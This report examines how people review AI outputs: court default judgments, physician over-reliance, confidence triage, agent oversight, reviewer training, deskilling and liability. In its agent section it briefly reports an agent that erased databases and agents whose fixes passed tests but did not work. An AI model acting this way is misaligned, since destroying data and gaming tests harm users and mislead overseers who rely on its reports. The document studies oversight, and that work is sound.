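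*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier experiments to distinguish two kinds of explanation. Explanations of which inputs influenced a model, or of how it supposedly reasoned, have increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let people check a recommendation against the relevant evidence can reduce it. A language model's account of its own reasoning also may not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

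### An assistant that cites the court file

Worledge and colleagues built a system on this principle for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. If somebody who is sued over a debt does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment without hearing the other side. Only 6 per cent of these defendants respond, so a reviewer at the court is often the only person who might notice a defect in the claim. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each.

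The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 per cent, the creditor should have received less money, and 32 per cent had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

Their assistant uses language models to check case files, which average about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements. It finds relevant passages, verifies them, then writes a recommendation based on them. Earlier research found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they work in this order than when they write the answer and citations together. The reviewer sees each recommendation with the supporting quotation or table highlighted in the original document.

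In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent and review time by up to 34 per cent. This would be expected if the citations helped mainly by making checking easier.

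Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting relevant passages cut the time they needed by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. To check a summary, a reader still has to find the source passage, which a highlight already marks.

The students had more time and resources than the court's staff, so the researchers regard their estimate of the benefit as conservative. They may be right, since a clerk with four minutes has more to gain from a faster search. But she may also accept a recommendation without opening the highlighted page, and then the citation would not help her catch an error.

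The reference answers were also somewhat uncertain. Three law-student research assistants assessed each case, and the researchers used the majority view. On whether the evidence supported the claimed debt balance, agreement between two assistants was only moderate after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

Citations are better at proving that something is in a file than that something is missing. If the assistant reports that no valid sworn declaration exists, it has no passage to highlight, and the reviewer must search the file herself. An accurate quotation can also mislead if another page contradicts it. To catch the contradiction, the reviewer has to read parts of the file that the system did not show her.

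Citations have had less encouraging results with doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the model was right and the physicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if they found no support in its sources, and 77 per cent if they did. But when the model was wrong and they had been right, a source that seemed to support the model lowered their chance of keeping their answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

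If citations caused all of this difference, they would add 43 good switches for every 100 chances to make one, and 57 bad switches for every 100 chances to make one. They would do more good than harm only if the model was right in more than 57 per cent of such disagreements. But these figures probably overstate the citations' effect, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those the model had already persuaded may have been more willing to see support.

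A citation can also prove more in the court task than in the medical one. The court's requirements are largely about what the documents contain, so the right passage can settle the question. A medical source can support a general statement without being relevant to the patient, and the doctor needs clinical knowledge to notice this.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

A screen can warn the reviewer that an answer may be wrong, instead of explaining the answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their first trial, doctors with flawed suggestions had scored lower than doctors with sound ones. This time, they gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six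 recommendations.

Half the doctors saw only the recommendation. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each case. The percentage was the average of the ratings that three language models from different families had given the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level, and green only at 100 per cent. If the usual accuracy were 90 per cent, for example, ratings of 95, 85 and 60 would average 80 and turn the light red.

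Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, so it already reflects any points lost when doctors abandoned a sound recommendation because of a red or orange light.

Qazi and colleagues call the warning a behavioural nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting them, but the light also gave doctors new information about how three other models had assessed the recommendation. The doctors may have become more careful in general, or they may only have learned which cases to distrust. A third group shown lights unrelated to the case would help to separate these explanations. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, and in the heart-sound trial an accuracy figure seems to have encouraged too much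 trust.

Warnings would be less informative in daily work, where errors are rarer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. The doctor would see 116 red lights, of which only 18 would mark a real error. She might reasonably start to give them less attention. The other models may also be good at spotting errors that researchers plant, yet share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

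### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can also use a confidence score to decide which cases a person sees. Suppose a system handles 1,000 applications and gets 60 wrong. It sends a reviewer the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 40 of the errors. She corrects 75 per cent of the wrong outputs she sees and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the right ones, so she fixes 30 errors and introduces about three. That leaves about 33 errors, made up of the 10 she misses, the three she introduces and the 20 in cases she never sees.

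If she reviewed all 1,000 cases equally well, 34 errors would remain. She would catch 15 of the confident errors but make about 16 more correct outputs wrong. Sending her only the doubtful cases leaves about as many errors with a fifth of the work. But even a perfect reviewer could not reduce the total below 20 this way, because she would never see the errors the system is confident about.

Confident errors are hard to avoid because the confidence score and the answer come from the same system. If a misleading pattern in the data leads a model to the wrong answer, it can also raise the confidence score. Comparing several versions of a model doesn't solve this if they all learned the same pattern.

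Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the model, for instance with or without worked examples, and checked the results against human coders' labels. All eight were between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent accurate, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels from different setups.

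If an office accepted every label on which the eight setups agreed and sent the rest to a person, the reviewer would get about 290 questions, based on Yorke's figures. All eight setups agreed on the remaining 900 or so, but on 191 of those their label differed from the human one. Her standard setup made about 365 errors, so more than half would remain even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Some of the 191 may be cases where the human coders were wrong or where two topics were defensible, but the office would never look at them.

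Yorke also tried a rule that refers an output for review if its score is below 0.99. Depending on the setup, the rule selected between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the outputs, or about 11 to 490 questions. The share varied partly because the score came from one point in the model's text, which could fall before the final answer when the model wrote out its reasoning first. An agency could therefore truthfully state that it sends uncertain cases to staff while its staff saw almost none of them.

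Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but an organisation still needs a way to find out what its confidence score misses. The simplest way is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases too. In the example with 1,000 applications, a random 200 of the 800 confident cases would contain about five errors. Correcting those would make little difference to the total, but the organisation could use them to estimate how many other errors it has let through.

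### Separate roles for doctor and machine

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, has argued with the cardiologist Eric Topol that doctors and AI should have separate roles rather than work on every case together. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports the evidence Rajpurkar presented from a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model was better than 78 per cent of them at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, but its help made them no more accurate on average. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also found no average gain in accuracy, but Rajpurkar co-authored that experiment too, so it is not independent confirmation.

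AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and doctors should read the rest. A doctor would see the AI's opinion only if she was uncertain. This would save time, spare her from weighing an opinion she tends to misjudge, and protect her from anchoring when she already has a firm view.

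One objection is that nobody would then check the AI's confident errors. The doctor's confident errors would also go unchecked, since she would see the AI's opinion only when she had doubts, and confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the heart-sound trial, participants became less confident in their first answers from block to block, although those answers remained about as accurate.

The value of separation depends on whether a reviewer would correct more of the AI's confident answers than she would spoil. Rajpurkar himself warns that an average can hide "winners and losers", because some clinicians do better with AI and others worse. A hospital that applied the same division of work to every doctor could take the AI's help away from those who use it well.

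### Reviewing an agent's actions

Reviewing becomes harder when a system takes many actions in a row. An AI agent is a program that plans its own steps and uses tools to carry them out, for instance by editing files or running commands. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. A reviewer who looks only at the finished product may not see which step failed, and some steps cannot be undone. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent made by the company Replit that erased databases.

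In interviews, 17 developers who regularly used software agents at work described oversight that often began before the agent did anything. They set up controls, then worked out a plan with the agent, monitored it while it ran, and reviewed its output afterwards.

Each stage of the work gives a reviewer a different advantage. Suppose a developer wants an agent to reorganise a customer database. Before it starts, she can deny it permission to delete records, which prevents one kind of disaster even if she doesn't monitor its work. When she reads its plan, she may notice that the plan doesn't do what she asked, and correcting a sentence takes less time than correcting 2,000 lines of code. While the agent is running, she can stop it, but only if she is watching at the right moment. Once it has finished, she has the most evidence, but any damage may be permanent.

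The developers found code written by agents hard to review, and some took a shortcut by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are easy to run, and their results don't depend on how convincing the code looks, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Other researchers have found agents' repairs that passed every test and still didn't work. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, much as Yorke's eight setups gave the same wrong labels.

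Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Their participants were experienced, so people with less expertise may find the work even harder. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews cannot measure how many of an agent's mistakes these developers caught.

Some division of effort seems unavoidable. A developer who spends ten seconds approving each of an agent's 200 actions will be clicking for more than half an hour, with little time to think about any of them. If the agent carries out the reversible steps alone but must stop before the five that delete data or send something outside the company, she can spend six minutes on each of those in the same time.

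## Selecting and training reviewers

A developer who spends six minutes reviewing a risky deletion will stop a bad one only if she can recognise it. An organisation therefore has to find or train reviewers with three kinds of competence, which do not always go together.

The most obvious skill a reviewer needs is the ability to do the task unaided. A radiologist, for example, should be able to find a cancer on a mammogram with the software's marks switched off. She also needs to know where the system fails, such as often marking old scars or tending to miss a certain type of tumour. Finally, she has to know how to challenge the system within her hospital, including whom to tell when the marks look wrong, what evidence to save and how to get a colleague to act on it. The Duke nurses who phoned emergency doctors about sepsis scores had learned a good deal about how to do this. A person may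 have one of these skills without the others, as when the engineer who built a system knows its weaknesses better than anyone but can't read a mammogram.

The experts in workshops run by Faas and colleagues knew how to mark student answers but knew little about the AI that had marked them. Many checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses and could look for points it had wrongly awarded.

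### Passport officers and face examiners

Australian passport officers use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the eight most similar faces. An officer then decides whether the applicant is among them. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this task using real passport photographs. Each participant had up to 18 seconds to judge each of 180 lists, half of which included an older photograph of the applicant.

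Seven specialist examiners, who analyse suspected frauds in detail, were right 69.1 per cent of the time. The 24 ordinary reviewers, who check these lists as one of many daily tasks, scored 48.1 per cent, and 48 untrained people scored 47.6 per cent. Somebody who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50 per cent and caught no frauds.

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and the longest-serving were no more accurate than the rest. Officers check about 60 lists a day, so an officer who does this 200 days a year will have checked nearly 100,000 in eight years. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), reported similar results for officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them. These officers accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent photographs.

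All this practice probably teaches officers little because they rarely find out when they are wrong. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At 60 applications a day, an officer would see a fraudulent one about every seven working days, and if she missed it, she would usually not find out. They also mention experiments in which people matched faces better after getting feedback on their answers or when working in groups.

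The examiners' advantage was also narrower than the overall scores suggest. They picked the wrong face less often, whether or not the applicant was in the list, but when he was in it, they were about as likely as everyone else to answer that he was not. In a real office, they might therefore have sent about as many fraudulent applications for a second look as the students, but they would have identified the right match more often and suspected fewer honest applicants.

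It is unclear whether ability or training explains the advantage. The passport office did not formally select its examiners, but people who were good at comparing faces may have been more inclined to stay in the job. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so selection alone could have produced the whole gap. If the ordinary reviewers' scores followed a normal curve, the best quarter would have averaged about 68 per cent, almost as much as the examiners. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven examiners. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 35 percentage points.

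The way examiners work is some evidence that training helps. Most people take in a face as a whole, which is much harder when it is upside down. Edakoth and colleagues explain that examiners learn to compare individual features instead of relying on this overall impression. In studies that White and colleagues cite, turning faces upside down impaired examiners less than students, and the examiners' expertise was most evident when they had longer to look. But some recommended methods of comparing faces have failed to improve accuracy, so a course in face comparison is not necessarily useful.

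A researcher would have to test recruits, train a randomly chosen half and test everyone again to separate the two explanations. Employers can benefit from selection before this is settled, because differences between people are large and stable across tests. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff with a simulation of the job. Their percentages may not hold for today's systems, since newer algorithms can present people with harder comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more false matches than their untrained volunteers did, but they did not test any trained examiners.

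### What a course can teach

General AI literacy courses usually explain what language models can do, how to word a request and why the answers need checking. The doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken 20 hours of AI training, yet those given flawed AI suggestions scored well below those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

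A general warning that a system makes errors mainly changes a reviewer's threshold for overriding it, rather than her sensitivity (her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones). If she learns that 5 per cent of answers are wrong, but not which 5 per cent, she can only become more suspicious of all of them. To improve her sensitivity, she needs to know what this system's errors look like or where they occur.

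Training can let reviewers experience the system's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later looked up more of the readings that could confirm or refute the aid's advice, although they still did not check everything. The experiment had too few participants to establish how many wrong diagnoses this training would stop people from accepting.

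Reviewers also have to train on the kinds of failure they will meet at work. In a similar experiment with 45 people, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (*Experience of automation failures in training*, 2016) gave some trainees an aid that overlooked faults. When the aid later diagnosed a fault wrongly, these trainees were very likely to follow it, because their training had shown them only that it could miss faults. A police trainee who has practised only on risk levels that are too low may be similarly unprepared to catch an invented detail in a fluent summary.

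Reviewers can also learn which types of case a model gets wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) presents a way to teach this. A program searches past cases for groups in which people would rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. Trainees then practise on examples from each group and get feedback. This training made people about 5 per cent more accurate at detecting traffic lights in degraded street images, but it did not clearly help them answer multiple-choice questions with an AI's assistance.

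Teaching reviewers a model's weak spots during onboarding depends on errors that cluster in cases a person can recognise, so that a rule such as "be careful with night-time images" can cover them. No short rule will describe errors scattered among cases that look ordinary. The lessons can also go out of date whenever the vendor updates the model, and a reviewer who keeps doubting the old weak spots may waste effort there and miss new ones.

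### False weapons in real bags

Airport security officers can practise on the job through threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the officer does not know which images it has altered. If she raises the alarm, she gets a message that the weapon was fictitious, and if she lets the bag through, the message shows what she missed.

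Planting fake threats on the screen gives security officers the feedback that passport officers lack. It also makes threats more common, which matters because people tend to overlook rare targets. White and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people became worse at detecting mismatched photo IDs when only 10 per cent were mismatched. If 0.5 per cent of an office's outputs are wrong, planting errors in another 2 per cent would increase the errors a reviewer meets from one output in 200 to one in 40.

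White and colleagues suggest measuring passport officers in the same way, by inserting known matches into their daily lists. Other organisations can do the same if they know the right answers. A court could plant an error by changing the date of the last payment in an AI recommendation, because the case file shows the true date. A police force would find it harder to plant a wrong risk level, because it seldom knows the right one. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the system's own, and Ghanem's proposed ratio measures this difference.

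A manager needs many planted errors before she can judge one reviewer. If the reviewer's true correction rate is *h* and she meets *n* planted errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

For a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and meets one planted error a day, this gives:

| Planted errors | Margin of error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 percentage points | 4 weeks |
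| 50 | ±14 percentage points | 10 weeks |
| 100 | ±10 percentage points | 20 weeks |
| 400 | ±5 percentage points | 80 weeks |

For most purposes, about 100 planted errors per reviewer seems a reasonable minimum. To distinguish a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors from one who corrects 80 per cent, a manager needs to test each on about 80. Very short tests are nearly useless because a reviewer who corrects 70 per cent of errors will catch five out of five about one time in six. Ten reviewers together see 100 planted errors in two weeks, which is enough to estimate a rough team average but not to identify which of them needs help.

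She also has to measure false overrides. If the false override rate is about 2 per cent, she needs about 750 outputs confirmed to be correct to estimate it to within one percentage point.

### Whether using AI wears the skill away

Reviewers who can work unaided may lose that skill through disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Once the software was introduced, the examination date determined whether it was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

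Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and were less focused without them.

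But the centres had also become much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

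The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought 28.4 per cent to about 34. A loss of unaided skill does not easily explain why detection with AI was also lower than expected. The busier schedule or a change in the patients may have lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI.

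Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that randomised trials exaggerate the software's benefit because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. That is possible, and many observational studies have found no benefit from such software. The study cannot show which explanation is right. It found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

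In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe only if the hospital preserves the unaided skills needed when the software is missing or misleading. They propose regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

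A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI.

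These results are more compatible with the Polish ones than they seem. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary.

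A longer study by Okumura and colleagues is mildly reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes this as evidence that doctors learn from the software. But doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

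Even a temporary loss of unaided skill matters to a reviewer who works with AI every day, because she needs that skill when the software misses something. An audit with the AI switched off would reveal a general decline in detection, but not whether she searches less carefully when the AI is on. To find that out, the hospital would also have to count the growths that both she and the software missed.

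### Where the next reviewers come from

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they used AI, but their successors may not get that much. In a column for Business Today, a partner at KPMG India argues that credit analysts and claims specialists have traditionally developed judgment by doing junior work and learning from corrections. Companies often automate that work first, although they need experienced people to oversee the AI.

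Suppose each trainee at an insurance company used to settle 1,000 small claims a year, and a senior colleague sent back the ones the trainee got wrong. If a system takes over the small claims, trainees lose both the practice and the corrections, and they are not ready for the difficult claims that remain. Because the current reviewers learned the job before the system arrived, the company may not notice the problem for years, until those reviewers retire.

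The column gives no data on how often this happens. Colonoscopy provides some evidence, although AI changed the trainees' work less there. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no significant loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors. These trainees still carried out the examinations while software marked areas on the screen, whereas a trainee at the insurance company never sees the small claims.

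The insurance company could keep some small claims for its trainees. If the system receives 100,000 a year and the company sets aside a random 5 per cent, five trainees get 1,000 each. They should settle the claims before they see the system's answer, and a senior colleague should check every disagreement and a few of the agreements. This costs more than letting the system settle them, but it also gives the company an independent check on the system.

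### A training programme

An organisation could combine these methods in the following order. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Reviews realistic cases with known answers | Indirect: people differ greatly and consistently at matching faces |
| Unaided practice | Handles ordinary cases without AI and gets corrections | Indirect: feedback improves face matching |
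| Exposure to failures | Meets every kind of error the system makes | Tested in small laboratory experiments: people checked more |
| Onboarding | Learns where this version errs, and relearns it after updates | Tested: helped with street images but not clearly with questions |
| Challenge practice | Rehearses refusing an output, reporting a fault and asking for the system to be stopped | Apparently untested |
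| Planted errors | Gets feedback on planted errors during normal work | Airports use the method, but its effect on the review of other AI outputs is uncertain |
| Work with the AI off | Spends regular periods unaided, with a separate audit | Proposed by van de Sande and colleagues, and apparently untested |

A large employer could test one of the uncertain steps by randomly assigning reviewers to take it now or six months later. With 20 people in each group, 50 planted errors per person, and as much variation in skill as among the Australian passport officers, the employer could reliably detect a gain of about 15 percentage points in the correction rate, but not a gain of 5. If it also tested everyone beforehand, it could detect smaller gains by comparing each reviewer's score with their earlier one.

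## The authority, time and legal protection a reviewer needs

Even a well-trained reviewer will miss errors if her employer gives her no time to open the file. She may also notice an error and leave it if she expects trouble for overriding the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. She needs the causal power to change the system's output or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know how to avert it. She also needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

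Many philosophers also consider power, knowledge and self-control necessary for moral responsibility. An employer who deprives a reviewer of power or knowledge makes her ineffective as a safeguard and, on this view, has no good grounds for blaming her when something goes wrong.

The definition is hard to refute because it requires only "sufficient" knowledge, so whenever a reviewer misses an error, one can conclude that she knew too little. Sterz and colleagues also don't specify how much power or knowledge a particular job requires. One therefore cannot use the four conditions to predict how many errors a reviewer will correct, but they help to explain why a review failed.

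### How organisations undermine review

An organisation can give a reviewer a way to intervene that has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. A reviewer's power can also be limited to one direction, as with Spanish police officers, who can raise a VioGén risk level but cannot lower it.

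Reviewers often know too little about the information entered into the system. An officer who understands VioGén perfectly will still get a wrong risk level if a frightened woman has played down the threats against her.

Self-control includes the ability to pay attention. A very uneventful job can make any normal person's mind wander, and exhaustion has a similar effect. Telling staff to concentrate probably won't help much with either. Sterz and colleagues recommend work with some variety, autonomy and feedback, and they warn that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. Faas and colleagues say motivating work may also improve a reviewer's intentions, although designers can't do much about somebody who means harm.

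An employer can also weaken a reviewer's intentions by giving her two jobs. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. The two jobs conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper.

Paperwork can also discourage overrides. If a reviewer has to write a report every time she overrides an output, she may leave a wrong one unchanged because she can't think how to justify the change. But having to explain her decisions may also make her more careful. An employer could keep that benefit without discouraging overrides by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those in which she accepted the output.

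Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a reviewer has full authority, stays alert and wants to do well, but has time to learn the facts in only one case in ten. In the other nine she is guessing, and her authority does not make the guesses more accurate.

### Reviewing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, seem to have had even less time than that. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PXDX. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would pay for with each illness. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000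 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, about 3,000 per working day. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's claims took her about an hour. Cigna would have needed more than 30 full-time doctors to spend five minutes on each of her claims.

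Cigna had a financial reason not to read the files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs more than $135, these denials save money only if nobody reviews them properly. A legal duty to sign each denial would hardly change these costs, but a duty to read each file might have made it cheaper for Cigna to pay the claims.

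Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and it denied that its doctors could use the system to reject claims without examining them. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from receiving care. The company declined to give further details. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the figures in its spreadsheet were denials.

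The 1.2 seconds do not show that the denials were wrong. If the only question is whether a diagnosis code matches a list, a computer can answer it and the doctor adds nothing. But Cigna told at least one patient that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", which is a judgment about him, not a code. An outside doctor later read his records and disagreed. Two Cigna members have sued the company in California for failing to review claims thoroughly, according to The Hospitalist.

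The doctors may not have been lazy, and more conscientious ones would have worked under the same conditions. Every month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, and former employees describe a process in which the doctors never saw the patient's records.

Most caseloads are less extreme, and a manager can work out beforehand how much time they allow. If a reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing, her average time per case is as follows:

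| Cases a day | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 30 | 12 minutes |
| 90 | 4 minutes |
| 300 | 72 seconds |
| 3,000 | 7 seconds |

Four minutes is about what the court staff in Los Angeles had for a file averaging 55 pages.

An average time per case can still mislead, because disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to clear 300 cases and needs 60 seconds to check each one. That leaves her an hour for overrides. If each override takes another ten minutes, for a report and a phone call, she can override six outputs a day. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 15 of the outputs will be wrong, so she can correct at most 40 per cent of them without missing her target, even if she recognises them all. A lower target or a shorter report form would raise that limit, but more training would not.

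### The nearest person to blame

A reviewer without power or time may still take the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this position to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over the system.

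Elish's main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

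Elish accepts that the operators on duty that night made the accident worse. But other people had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters. Early newspaper reports attributed the accident mainly to human error, but they counted only the operators' errors.

The safety driver of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Her job was to take over in an emergency, so she had the power to brake. But it is doubtful that anyone can stay alert for long in a car that nearly always drives itself, so the case raises a question about self-control in the sense Sterz and colleagues intend. Elish's article discusses a few well-known accidents, so it can show how operators come to be blamed but not how often they are blamed unfairly.

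People who oversee a system without a meaningful choice seem to sense that they had little control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A court or an employer may judge their part in the outcome differently.

An experiment with mock jurors gives some idea of how a court might judge a reviewer's mistake when AI is involved. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 participants read about lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 56 per cent sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters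 did when the AI had found it. A correct AI finding can therefore leave a radiologist who misses the problem in a worse legal position than having no AI at all.

The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist could protect herself by working in a different order. In their 2026 experiment, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag and concluded that a patient had no bleeding in the brain. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, while in the other she read it both before and after seeing the flag.

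The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient with one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) with two. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the single-reading group as almost 50 per cent more likely to side against the radiologist, but the counts give 41 per cent.

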